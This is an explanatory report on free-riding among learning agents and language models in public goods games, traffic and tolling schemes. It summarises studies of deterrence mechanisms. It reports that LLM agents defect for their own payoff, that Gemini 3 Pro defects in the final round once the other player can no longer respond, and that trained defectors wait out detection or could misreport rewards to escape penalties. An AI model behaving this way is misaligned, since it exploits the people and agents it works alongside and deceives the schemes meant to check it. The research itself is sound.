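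The researchers also tested the method on pairs of small language models. The two models solved school maths problems in three rounds, and each saw the other's previous answer before revising its own. The score was the share of problems that both got right. For a pair of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, it was 71.1% under IPPO and 84.8% under SRPO. In the other five pairings, it was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher under SRPO. These models had no private cost of effort, so the gain is better evidence of resistance to a partner's mistakes than of less free-riding.

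### Language models with a public good

Larger language models can play such games without special training because they can read the rules. Between January and March 2025, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had models play 15 rounds of a public goods game in groups of seven (*Corrupted by Reasoning*, 2025). They did not tell the models what to aim for.

In each round, an agent chooses one of two groups. It then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its group's pool. The pool grows by 60% and is split equally among all members. If all seven agents join the same group and contribute everything, each gets 32 tokens from this stage. A lone free-rider would keep its 20 tokens and get a share of the others' contributions, for a total of 47.4.

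Only one of the groups, the sanctioning institution, lets its members respond to free-riding. Each member has another 20 tokens, and can spend one to give another member a token or to take three away. If each of the six others spent one token on punishing the free-rider, it would lose 18 tokens, more than the 15.4 it had gained. But each of the six would do better by leaving the others to pay for the punishment.

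The table compares the results with data from an earlier human experiment. A decision counts as free-riding if the agent contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riding decisions | Chose the sanctioning institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | near 0% at the end | 92.9% at the end |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% |
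| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each contributed less than any of the other four models. The o1-mini groups drifted towards contributing nothing, and one agent's explanation was that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Every language model also rewarded more often than it punished, the reverse of what humans did.

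Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not by itself lead to cooperation. Their data support that conclusion, but not the stronger claim that reasoning causes free-riding. Within o3-mini, the average contribution rose with the amount of reasoning. The figures for high-effort o3-mini and o1-preview each come from a single run, and the reasoning models differ from the others in many ways besides reasoning.

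Agents' earnings also depend on more than their contributions. The high-effort o3-mini agents earned an average of 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Their contributions should have brought them about 47.5 tokens before sanctions, so they must have lost about 10 tokens a round to being punished and paying to punish others.

### Are newer models different?

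Results from early 2025 are a poor guide to current models, because the tendency to cooperate has changed sharply between versions. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. The cooperation rates below come from prisoner's dilemma-type games, which are related to public goods games but usually have two players.

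| Model | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 26.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% |

People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play such a game once. Which company made a model was a better predictor of how often it cooperated than its size, generation or reasoning ability. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without reasoning differed by only 2 percentage points.

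An agent can also cooperate at a high rate overall while planning to defect at the end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half its decisions in each of the first nine rounds but never in the tenth and last, when the other player could no longer respond. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in that round. The last round is arguably the one that matters for road traffic, because two drivers may never meet again.

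Newer reasoning models do seem to recognise when cooperation doesn't conflict with self-interest. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 always cooperated in a game where cooperating was also best for each player, whereas older models without reasoning did not always do so. The newer models also took more account of the other player's strategy.

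Instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) describes a public goods game with four agents and the option of punishment. When the agents were told to maximise their final earnings, contributions fell to almost nothing. An owner who gives a software agent that instruction may unintentionally make it a free-rider.

The length of an agent's memory can matter too. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that the average reward of GPT-OSS-120B in a public goods game fell from 1.43 to 1.04 as the number of past rounds it could see rose from 1 to 80. With reasoning switched on, it fell from 1.36 to 1.02. With no history, the reward was 1.00, so the agents did best with a short history.

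An operator also cannot count on these agents to police one another. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), adding a punishment stage did not increase cooperation for models of any size. Some models punished those who had contributed most. A 32-billion-parameter model did punish low contributors, but its group gained nothing from that either.

It is unclear how stable these habits are. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 models with downloadable weights in several classic experiments. In the public goods game, eight of the 11 models compared made first-round contributions close to those of people, but none matched people's contributions at the end. Reversing the order of the two listed actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Results that depend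 on how a question is laid out are a weak basis for predicting what an agent will do in a real negotiation.

### When selfish vehicles help everyone

Self-interested learning doesn't have to lead to free-riding. *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2025) found that automated vehicles trained mainly to drive fast could improve traffic for human drivers as well. The same researchers had earlier found that cars and trucks on the I-80 motorway separated in a way that benefited both, which they call collective rationality.

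The simulated road was a three-lane circle, 1 kilometre long. Between 25% and 75% of the vehicles were automated and learned when to change lanes. Their reward was their own speed minus a penalty for each lane change. They received no direct penalty for slowing other vehicles, unlike the vehicles that Psarou and colleagues trained to account for delays to others.

Over 2,000 rounds of training, the automated vehicles learned to change lanes less often and to gather in platoons, mostly in the middle and left lanes. Human-driven cars changed lanes more often and moved towards the right. Maximum traffic flow was 90 to 130 vehicles an hour per lane higher than under the simulator's standard lane-changing rules.

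The benefit comes from shorter gaps between vehicles. In the simulation, a human driver stays at least 1.5 seconds behind any vehicle. An automated vehicle stays 1.25 seconds behind a human driver, but only 1 second behind another automated vehicle, because the two can communicate. Suppose ten vehicles of each kind share a circular lane. If they alternate, the gaps add up to 27.5 seconds. If the automated vehicles drive together, the total is 25.25 seconds, about 8% less. An automated vehicle that joins others can follow more closely, and human drivers lose nothing because their gaps stay the same.

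Human drivers received about 65% of the road space that this freed, according to a theoretical model fitted to the simulation. Most of the benefit was therefore an externality, but the automated vehicles sacrificed little or nothing to produce it. Chen and colleagues count a result as better for everyone if neither group is more than 4% slower than before. Human drivers were no more than 1% slower in all 12 combinations of traffic density and vehicle mix. The automated vehicles exceeded 1% in at least one combination, so they were slightly worse off there.

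Several features of the experiment helped private and common interests to coincide. Chen and colleagues penalized lane changes partly because they disturb other traffic. Without that penalty, a vehicle might weave more. The experiment also left out fully congested roads, where their theory predicts no gain from separating. The vehicles could choose only their lane, while a fixed model controlled their speed and following distance, so they could not learn to tailgate or to force their way into a small gap.

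All the automated vehicles also belonged to one company and shared a single neural network, the program that chose their actions, so what one vehicle learned, they all learned. If weaving helped the vehicle that did it but slowed the rest of the fleet, the network would learn from both effects. Competing companies would train separate networks, and one company might gain from a policy that it would not want every company to use. Chen and colleagues leave multiple manufacturers to future work.

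In the apple game, the kitchen and the circular road, agents practised for thousands or millions of steps in a closed world they could not leave, where mistakes lost them points rather than causing real crashes. The language models read about tokens and wrote down a choice. These experiments do not show how often a vehicle on a public road would learn to free-ride, or how much it would gain. They do make it likely that the answer depends on details a manufacturer chooses, such as the reward, the permitted actions and the training partners. For example, a car that practises only among simulated drivers who always brake for it could learn to rely on their braking.

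A more direct test would fix the policies of all but one vehicle on Chen and colleagues' road and let that vehicle keep learning to maximize only its own speed. Any increase in its speed would be its gain from deviating, which comparing human-driven and automated vehicles does not measure.

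## Can a group of learning agents deter a free-rider without a central authority?

Learning agents free-ride when they benefit from it, so the agents around them could try to remove the benefit. They cannot impose fines, but they can stop cooperating with a defector or compete with it for the resources it takes. Such a threat works only if the consequences matter to the defector and the other agents would follow through.

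### Punishment in repeated games

Suppose two agents play the same prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other agent does.

Ozdaglar (2010), in *Repeated Games*, considers two agents that both use grim trigger, cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting forever. An agent that defects gets 2 now and 0 in every later round, while one that keeps cooperating gets 1 in every round. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, steady cooperation is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ). This is at least the 2 from defecting when δ is at least 1/2. If δ is instead the chance of another round, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when the expected number of rounds, counting the current one, is at least two.

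Grim trigger, in which the other nine agents stop contributing for good once one defects, could also keep all ten contributing. A defector would get 9 once instead of 7 in every round, so an agent gains nothing by defecting if δ is at least 2/9. But this punishment harms all ten agents, and a single faulty sensor could set it off.

Tit-for-tat is milder. An agent that uses it cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. A partner that defects once and then returns to cooperating gets 2 and then −1, instead of 1 in both rounds. This too is no gain if δ is at least 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* says that tit-for-tat won both of Robert Axelrod's tournaments for computer programs, but finished only fourteenth out of 50 in a close repeat two decades later. It works badly when agents make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players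 defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other and average 0.5 a round instead of 1.

Both strategies fail in theory if the agents know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both agents defect. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens, they also defect in the round before it, and so on back to the first. In practice, people tend to cooperate in long games until the last few rounds. One explanation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that each player thinks the other might be using tit-for-tat, which makes it worth cooperating until the end is near. Gemini 3 Pro's play in the ten-round games, where it never cooperated in the final round, looks similar.

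Carrying out a threat can also hurt the punisher too much to be worthwhile. In one of Ozdaglar's examples, an agent can gain 1 by defecting. Its partner can respond by holding the agent's payoff to zero, but only by losing 100 in every round. The agent would cooperate if it believed the threat, but once it has defected, the partner is better off backing down, just as a platoon backs down when a car forces its way in.

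Strangers on the road usually don't meet again, so a driver who free-rides faces no later response from the others unless a record such as karma follows the driver. In a lasting group, such as a fleet or a set of machines that share a network, agents can respond to one another directly.

### When is it worth contesting a free-rider?

Savcı's game of June 2026 specifies how much is lost when agents fight back against a free-rider. At each step, a group of agents has one unit of a resource, and every agent either claims it or yields. A lone claimant gets the whole unit. If several agents claim it, they split a fraction 1 − c equally and the rest is wasted. If nobody claims it, the unit goes to the agent that has collected least so far. Compliant agents can therefore take turns by all yielding, but a defector can claim every unit while they do.

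Suppose one defector claims, and the worst-off compliant agent has to decide whether to contest it. If the compliant agent yields, it gets nothing and the defector gets 1. If it also claims, each gets (1 − c)/2, so the compliant agent gains whenever c is below 1, and the defector loses. With c = 0.5, each gets 0.25. With c = 0.9, each gets only 0.05, so contesting hurts the defector badly but hardly rewards the compliant agent. With c = 1, the compliant agent gains nothing by contesting.

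This proof covers a single step, and the same arithmetic gives every agent an incentive to claim. Even if nobody has defected, an agent that considers only the current step never gets less by claiming than by yielding. If six agents all claimed at every step with c = 0.9, each would get 0.017 units a step, compared with 0.167 if they took turns. A good policy has to contest defectors without leading compliant agents to contest each other, and it has to infer the number of defectors from behaviour.

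### Six agents and a defector

To measure how well a team does this, Savcı uses the free-ride factor ρ:

ρ = (defectors' share of everything delivered) / (defectors' share of the group).

In a group of six, a lone defector's fair share is one sixth, so ρ is 1.5 if it collects a quarter of what the group receives and 6 if it takes everything. Units lost in contests don't count toward ρ, so ρ can be 1 even in a group that wastes nearly the whole resource. Savcı therefore also reports efficiency, the fraction of the resource that reaches any agent.

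The main experiment has six agents and 100 steps, with c between 0.3 and 0.9. Three teams trained without a defector, using existing methods for fair cooperation (GGF, FEN and SOTO). The fourth used Savcı's own method, CAN. After training, Savcı froze each team's policy and trained a new defector to collect as much as possible from that team.

| Team | Efficiency with no defector | ρ with a trained defector |
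|---|---|---|
| GGF | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| FEN | 0.68–0.98 | 3.0–6.0 |
| SOTO | 1 − c | 1.0 |
| CAN | 0.98 | 1.2–1.5 |
| Central allocator that always serves the worst-off | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The GGF team, which learned only to maximise a measure of welfare that favours the worst-off, yielded every time and lost everything to the defector. The SOTO team always claimed. No defector could do better than it, but with c = 0.9 it wasted 90% of the resource even when there was no defector. FEN ended up close to one of these two behaviours, depending on the run.

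CAN agents see what everyone has collected, how often each has claimed, and how much time has passed. An attention layer, a part of the neural network that learns whose records to weight most, combines this information into a decision to claim or yield. The team's reward is the compliant agents' average take minus a penalty for inequality among them. In training, the team faces a growing pool of defectors, each of which has learned to exploit an earlier version of the team. The number of defectors varies from zero to two, so the team cannot rely on a fixed response.

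The team seems to need to train against defectors that learn. When the same kind of team trained only against defectors that always claimed, a newly trained defector reached a ρ of 1.90 to 2.24. But adversarial training was not enough by itself. Savcı gave the other three methods the same training as CAN, and none became both efficient and hard to exploit beyond c = 0.3.

CAN reduces the incentive to defect but does not remove it. An agent that complies gets about 16.7 of the 100 units. With a trained defector present, between 83% and 96% of the resource still reached the agents. This range and the values of ρ imply that the defector collected roughly 19 to 21 units. It therefore gained about 2.5 to 4 units by defecting, compared with 83 units against a team that always yielded.

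### Deterrence and immunity

In the two settings where Savcı examined its timing, the trained defector learned to wait until the team had little time left to respond. It claimed almost nothing during the first three quarters of the game, then claimed in about 65% of the remaining steps. This is the last-round problem again. A game without a fixed end might reduce the problem, but Savcı did not test that.

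A second test used a committed defector, a simple program that claims at every step whatever the others do.

| c | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ, trained defector | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.51 | 1.20 |
| ρ, committed defector | 1.28 | 1.72 | 2.29 | 3.93 |

Savcı concludes that CAN provides deterrence but not immunity, which would mean keeping any defector to its fair share. Deterrence works only on defectors that change their behaviour to avoid punishment, and a committed defector never does. Contesting a committed defector also becomes less worthwhile as c rises, because the contester's reward shrinks towards zero.

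A committed defector can have a high ρ and still get less than it would have by complying. Suppose c is 0.9 and one compliant agent contests the defector in 95 of the 100 steps. The defector gets 5 + 95 × 0.05 = 9.75 units. All the agents together get only 14.5 units, so the defector's share is 67% and ρ is 4.0, but it would have had 16.7 units by complying. If a typical run looked like the averages in the table, the committed defector would have ended up below 16.7 units at all four values of c. The averages could still include some runs in which the team stopped contesting and the defector took almost everything.

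In the example, the compliant agents lose far more than the defector, because 85 of the 100 units go to waste. Self-interested owners would have no reason to install such a program unless they expected the other agents to back down, as in a game of chicken. A machine that behaved this way anyway would be more like a faulty or hostile machine than a free-rider, and a team that relies on deterrence has no good way to respond to it.

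At c = 1, where contesting brings the contester nothing, simple scripts did better than learned policies. Savcı tried versions of grim trigger and tit-for-tat that start contesting when an agent claims too often. They held trained defectors to a ρ of exactly 1.0 with no loss of efficiency, compared with about 1.8 under learned policies. The scripts always punish, and they lose nothing by doing so because yielding would also get them nothing. When c is lower, endless punishment destroys units that a more measured response could save. The scripts also depend on a threshold that Savcı tuned by hand for a known type of defector.

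How the group divides a contested unit also matters. In a variant where the richest claimant wins, a worst-off agent gains nothing by contesting, and a trained defector reached a ρ of about 5.5 against CAN. In another variant, where most units were small but a few were very valuable, CAN remained effective at moderate values of c, but ρ rose to 4.05 at c = 0.9.

### Why a crowd notices one defector late

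A team that learned in a group of six can play in larger groups without further training. It coped well when the number of defectors grew with the group. With c = 0.9 and one defector for every six agents, ρ fell from 2.5 in a group of six to 1.5 in a group of 48. But a lone defector among 48 reached a ρ of about 20.

The attention layer uses weighted averages, which a single agent in a group of 48 barely changes. The compliant agents in that group therefore hardly contested for about the first 30 steps, while the defector took whole units. The defector gained by deviating, because a fair share in a group this large is only 2.1 units, which it exceeds after three uncontested steps.

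Savcı improved detection by adding two signals: who claimed in the last step, and how suspicious the single most suspicious agent looks. Unlike an average, a maximum does not fade as the group grows. Together they lowered ρ from 20.2 to 6.9 in the group of 48. Some of the problem remains however good the detection is. If the team needs L of the T steps to notice the defector and contests it at every step after that, then for a group of N agents

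ρ ≈ N × L / (L + (T − L)(1 − c)).

With 48 agents, 100 steps and c = 0.9, a delay of one step gives a ρ of 4.4 and a delay of five steps gives 16.6. The early units matter so much because no agent gains much from the later contests.

### Exchanging differences in reward

Contesting a defector wastes resources. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol called DRIVE that changes the rewards agents learn from, without interfering with the resource.

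After each step, an agent that did at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own average reward in the current round of training and sends back the difference, which is negative if the neighbour is behind. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its own reward. Each neighbour that is behind raises its own reward by the size of the difference it sent. The agents then learn from the adjusted rewards.

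In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. If the defector keeps exploiting its partner, the partner's average reward is 0, so it replies with 0 − 5 = −5. The defector then learns from a reward of 5 − 5 = 0, and the partner from 0 + 5 = 5. The table shows one agent's reward before and after the exchange.

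| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 → 3 | 0 → 5 |
| Agent defects | 5 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

After the exchange, each agent does better by cooperating, whatever its partner does. Altmann and colleagues prove this for any two-player prisoner's dilemma, and for networks in which each agent plays a separate one with every neighbour. The proof covers the agents' incentives but does not guarantee that they will learn to cooperate.

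In effect, an agent that is ahead of its neighbours learns from the average reward of its worst-off neighbour instead of its own. In the ten-agent game, a lone defector gets 9 and the others get 6, so the defector would learn from a reward of 6, less than the 7 it would get by complying. The adjustment deducts the defector's full lead of 3 over the others, which is more than the 2 it gains by defecting.

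The penalty for defecting builds gradually. If a partner has averaged 3 so far, a first defection counts as 3, the same as cooperating. The penalty grows only as further defections lower the partner's average. Altmann and colleagues chose to use the average because responding to each result would punish agents for good luck.

A related method called MATE has agents send each other tokens of a fixed value. For the payoffs in the example, that value must be at least 1. If every payoff became ten times as large, someone would have to raise it to at least 10. DRIVE's adjustments grow with the payoffs, so it needs no such setting.

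Altmann and colleagues tested both methods in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two kinds of grid game. In the coin game, two or four agents collect coins for 1 point each, but an agent loses 2 points when another takes a coin of its colour. In the apple game, 12 agents harvest apples, which stop growing back if the agents pick them all. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE were the most cooperative methods in the larger games, and MATE was slightly ahead in the apple game. When the researchers changed the size of the rewards during training, DRIVE stayed cooperative apart from brief dips, while MATE deteriorated in nearly every case.

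### What if an agent stays silent or lies?

DRIVE needs the defector to take part, because the penalty starts with a message from the agent that is ahead. A defector that sends nothing keeps its 5, and its partner keeps 0. In Altmann and colleagues' own two-player analysis, 5 is the highest payoff in the game, though they argue that a silent agent loses the benefits of the exchange and gains no stable advantage. A defector could also avoid the penalty by reporting a reward of 0 instead of 5, because the exploited partner would then reply with a difference of 0.

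The protocol copes better with neighbours that don't reply. An agent uses the lowest response it receives, so one honest neighbour that it has exploited is enough to penalise it, even if all the others keep quiet or cover for it. Each agent therefore needs at least one compliant neighbour. But the same rule lets a single false accusation impose a heavy penalty on an agent that has done nothing wrong.

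A difference in reward also does not prove that an agent has defected. If the route plan sends a driver along the fast road, that driver earns a higher reward than those on the slow road while still following the plan. Altmann and colleagues assume in their theory that all agents are in the same situation, and leave mixed groups to future work.

Even when messages are honest, no money is transferred. The defector's learning program records 0, but its owner keeps the benefit of 5. The method works as long as owners don't change the setting, as with the vehicles that Psarou and colleagues trained to take others' delay into account.

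### Delegating to a mediator

Agents could avoid relying on honest messages by letting a shared program act for them. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) studies such programs, called mediators, which act only for the agents that consent.

In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation brings 2 each and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 7 and its partner loses 5. The mediator cooperates if both agents have delegated to it, and otherwise defects for the one that has. One agent's payoffs are then:

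| | Other defects | Other cooperates | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent defects | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent cooperates | −5 | 2 | −5 |
| Agent delegates | 0 | 7 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other agent delegates too. An agent that delegates doesn't have to trust its partner, because the mediator cooperates only when it controls both agents. In the experiment, two learning agents almost always defected without a mediator but delegated about 96% of the time when one was available.

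Free-riding returns with a third agent. Suppose each of three agents can put 1 unit into a pool, which is doubled and split equally among them. If everyone contributes, each gains 1. A mediator that tries only to maximise its members' total gain will contribute for them as soon as it has two members. Each member then gains 1/3, while the outsider gains 4/3. The outsider would gain only 1 by joining, so it stays out.

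The solution is for the mediator to cooperate slightly less often when an agent stays out. If it contributes for its two members only 75% of the time, the outsider's expected gain falls to 1, and it no longer benefits from staying out. The members' expected gain also falls, from 1/3 to 1/4, but only until the outsider joins. When all three agents have joined, the mediator always contributes.

Ivanov and colleagues train a mediator under two constraints. An agent that delegates to the mediator must do at least as well as it would on its own, and an agent that stays out must do no better than if it had joined. The first constraint is close to individual rationality, although the paper calls it incentive compatibility. The second deters free-riding. The mediator estimates what each agent would have received had it made the opposite choice, and gives a constraint more weight the more that constraint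 is violated.

The next table gives the average reward in the public goods game, on a scale where 1 means that everyone contributes.

| Agents | No mediator | Mediator without constraints | Mediator with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

With three agents, the constrained mediator learned to contribute 77% of the time for a group of two, close to the ideal 75%. In the larger groups, more than 90% of agents delegated to the constrained mediator, while the unconstrained mediator achieved almost nothing.

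The length of the commitment mattered more in a longer game, in which three agents could invest half of what they had in each of ten turns. When the agents could join or leave the mediator every turn, the constrained mediator reached 0.48. When they had to delegate for all ten turns or none, those that delegated could not defect in the last turn. The constrained mediator then reached 0.99, and even the unconstrained one reached 0.96.

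A mediator can also lose an agent by sacrificing too much of its payoff for the group. In another game, one agent can give up its whole payoff so that the other gets 5, which raises their total from 4 to 5. The mediator without constraints chose this sacrifice, and the sacrificed agent stopped delegating. The constrained mediator learned to mix the sacrifice with ordinary cooperation. Both agents kept delegating and got a total of about 4.35, close to 4.5, the highest total possible without driving either away. A route plan that leaves some drivers worse off than selfish routing could lose those drivers in the same way.

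Ivanov and colleagues cite a proof that, when all agents are in the same position, some mediator can achieve the highest total payoff with every agent willing to delegate to it. Their own training method guards only against agents leaving one at a time, so a group might still gain by leaving together.

### What does each method rely on?

Of the three methods, only DRIVE works without central control. In Savcı's game, the rules give unclaimed units to the worst-off agent, which makes it safe to yield. A mediator is a central authority for the agents that choose it.

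| | Contesting (CAN) | Reward exchange (DRIVE) | Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents must observe | Everyone's claims and totals | Their own rewards and neighbours' messages | Nothing about the others, but the mediator must know who has delegated |
| Agents must trust | The record of past claims | Neighbours to report honestly | The mediator to act as promised |
| Somebody must enforce | The rule for dividing the resource | Honest messages and the adjustment of rewards | Control over agents that have delegated |
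| A defector can still | Claim near the end or hide in a crowd | Stay silent | Stay out, but without gaining if the constraints hold |

The mediator leaves agents the least opportunity to defect because it makes the decision for them. Ivanov and colleagues run it centrally so that an agent cannot delegate and then act on its own, and suggest that cryptography might one day prevent this instead. Contesting requires the least trust, but it wastes resources and rewards an agent only if a contested resource still has some value.

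The results in all three papers come from abstract games, not from tests in traffic. Researchers have begun to compare such methods for language models too. *CoopEval* (2026) tests six models in four social dilemmas with several ways of supporting cooperation, including mediators and reputations that follow a player from one partner to the next.

On the road, contesting might work at a junction where two cars that both edge forward lose only a few seconds, but it would not work where a contest ends in a crash, as in a game of chicken. DRIVE needs neighbours that stay in contact long enough to compare average rewards, so it suits a fleet in training better than cars that meet briefly at a crossing. A mediator is closest to existing designs, since an intersection manager or a platoon's shared controller already acts for several vehicles. But it can put pressure on outsiders only by withholding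 cooperation, and it must still brake its vehicles when that is needed to prevent a crash.

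## What if agents stay out of the scheme or break its rules?

A mediator can hold its members to an agreement, and an intersection manager can charge every vehicle that requests a slot, but neither can control an agent that never signs up. An agent that does sign up may still break the rules if it expects to go unpunished. In either case, even a payment of the right size has no effect.

### Why join if outsiders benefit too?

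In the ten-agent game, an agent that stayed out could avoid the charge on defectors and still benefit if the other nine complied. It may therefore be hard to get agents to join a mechanism, even one that works well for its members.

*A Voluntary Participation Game with a Non-excludable Public Good* (Saijo and Yamato, 1999) models a game in which agents first decide whether to take part, and those who do then use the mechanism. In some cases, full participation is not an equilibrium under any mechanism that treats identical agents alike and is efficient for its participants.

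*Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms* (Saijo and Yamato, 2008) gives an example with two agents. An agent's payoff is the money it keeps plus a weight times the natural logarithm of the amount of the public good. Agent 1 has 3 units of money and a weight of 2, and agent 2 has 4 units and a weight of 3. The mechanism charges participants according to how much they value the good, so here each contributes an amount equal to its weight. The table gives agent 1's payoff, then agent 2's.

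| | Agent 2 joins | Agent 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 joins | 4.22 and 5.83 | 2.39 and 6.08 |
| Agent 1 stays out | 5.20 and 4.30 | No public good, the worst outcome for both |

The mechanism solves the free-rider problem among its members, but the decision to join is a game of chicken, in which each agent does better by joining if the other stays out and by staying out if the other joins.

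Agents gain more by staying out when the group is larger. Suppose all agents are identical. An agent that stays out keeps its whole contribution, but there is less of the public good. That loss is worth 69% of the contribution in a group of two, 11% in a group of ten and 1% in a group of 100. In a group of 100, an agent would gain by staying out even if that led 62 others to stay out too. Once one agent has joined, no other agent gains by joining, so the group ends up with one contributor and a hundredth of the efficient amount of the public good.

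People do not always behave this way. In *Non-Excludable Public Good Experiments* (Saijo, Yamato and Yokotani, 2003), pairs of participants first chose whether to commit to contributing nothing. The share who did so fell as the experiment went on. Saijo and Yamato (2008) attribute the cooperation in such experiments to spite, which their theory leaves out. Staying out becomes less attractive when a participant is willing to lose a little so that an outsider loses more.

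### Can volunteers strike a bargain?

Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) point out that agents are more likely to provide a public good that is either built or not. Suppose a roadside sensor costs 29 units and is worth 10 to each of ten agents. Three of them could pay 9.67 each and gain 0.33. None of the three would leave, because the other two together value the sensor at only 20 and would not build it. The sensor gets built, although the remaining seven agents pay nothing for it.

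The Coase theorem states that people who can make and enforce agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, object that an agreement is voluntary only if people can also choose not to take part in the bargaining. In their model, outcomes range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and even very small costs of reaching an agreement eliminate the efficient equilibrium.

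In the sensor example, suppose that attending the negotiations costs each agent 0.5. The three members would each end up 0.17 worse off, so they don't attend. Four members would come out ahead, paying 7.25 each for the sensor, but any one of them could leave and let the other three build it. No group is stable, so the sensor isn't built, even though it costs 29 and is worth 100. If each agent instead decides at random whether to attend, the chance of an efficient outcome falls as the group grows, according to a summary by Healy (2007).

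Shutting outsiders out may not solve the problem. In *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) study goods that a group can reserve for its members, and find cases in which an agent profits by letting the others pay and negotiating access afterwards. A haulage company might do this with a privately built platooning lane.

Dixit and Olson's remedy is a form of coercion. A city can coerce drivers by tolling every car on a road, whether or not the owner agrees. Where that is politically impossible, the city has to make joining the scheme worthwhile.

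### Paying drivers to accept tolls

In the example with two roads and 100 drivers, suppose each driver values a minute at €0.20 and the toll on road B applies only to volunteers. If 50 members take the slow road A, the outsiders can use B in 30 minutes. A member who left the scheme to join them would save 29.4 minutes, worth €5.88. To keep members from leaving, the city has to pay each of them at least €5.88 a day, or €294 in total. The outsiders together gain €300 a day compared with having no scheme, slightly more than the scheme costs. But neither the outsiders nor the members on A pay tolls, so the city has to find the money elsewhere.

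*Selecting Compliant Agents for Opt-in Micro-Tolling* (Hanna, Sharon and colleagues, 2019) simulated a voluntary tolling scheme. Members pay a toll on each stretch of road that rises with its current delay. Drivers who don't join take the quickest route and pay nothing on the same roads. The researchers suggest paying drivers a lump sum to join, since self-interested drivers would otherwise refuse. They also ask which drivers a city should recruit if it can afford only some of them.

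Their method estimates the net benefit of redirecting each driver. Suppose a driver's quickest route takes 20 minutes and has €3 in tolls, while another takes 24 minutes and has €1 in tolls. The tolls approximate the delay to others, so switching spares others about €2 of delay. It also adds 4 minutes to the driver's trip, which the driver values at €0.80, so the net benefit is about €1.20. The city recruits the drivers with the highest net benefit. If two drivers' net benefits are nearly equal, it prefers the one who values time less, because a smaller toll is enough to redirect that driver.

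In the San Antonio simulation, recruiting 7.6% of drivers improved welfare by 10.9%, measured by the value of everyone's travel time. In Sioux Falls, recruiting 18.7% improved it by 21.1%. Choosing members at random also helped, but usually less. In Austin, the method needed about 40% of drivers to get the best result, half as many as random selection needed.

When tolls reacted quickly to traffic, welfare peaked when around 20% of drivers were members, then levelled off or fell as more joined. With many members, a rise in one toll sent too many cars to another road at once, and the next change in tolls sent them back. Drivers who ignored the tolls reduced these swings.

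These simulations show what a small membership could achieve, but they don't estimate the cost of recruiting it. Hanna and colleagues assume that every driver they select joins, and they leave the size of the payment to future work. The selection rule could also create an incentive problem. If the best offers go to drivers whose usual routes delay others most, drivers have a reason to use congested roads until they receive an offer.

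### How large does a fine have to be?

Once drivers have joined, or the law has made them join, the operator has to catch those who break the rules. Suppose that defecting brings a gain of g, the operator detects a share p of defections, and the fine is F. A defector then gets g − pF on average. Someone who cares only about the average has no reason to defect if

pF ≥ g, or F ≥ g/p.

On the two roads, g is 29.4 × €0.20 = €5.88.

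| Chance of detection | Smallest fine that deters |
|---|---|
| 100% | €5.88 |
| 50% | €11.76 |
| 20% | €29.40 |
| 5% | €117.60 |
| 1% | €588.00 |

If 5% of defections are detected, the fine has to be about €118, or 20 times the gain from deviating. A fine based on the relative advantage of 14.6 minutes would be only about €58, too little to deter the first defectors.

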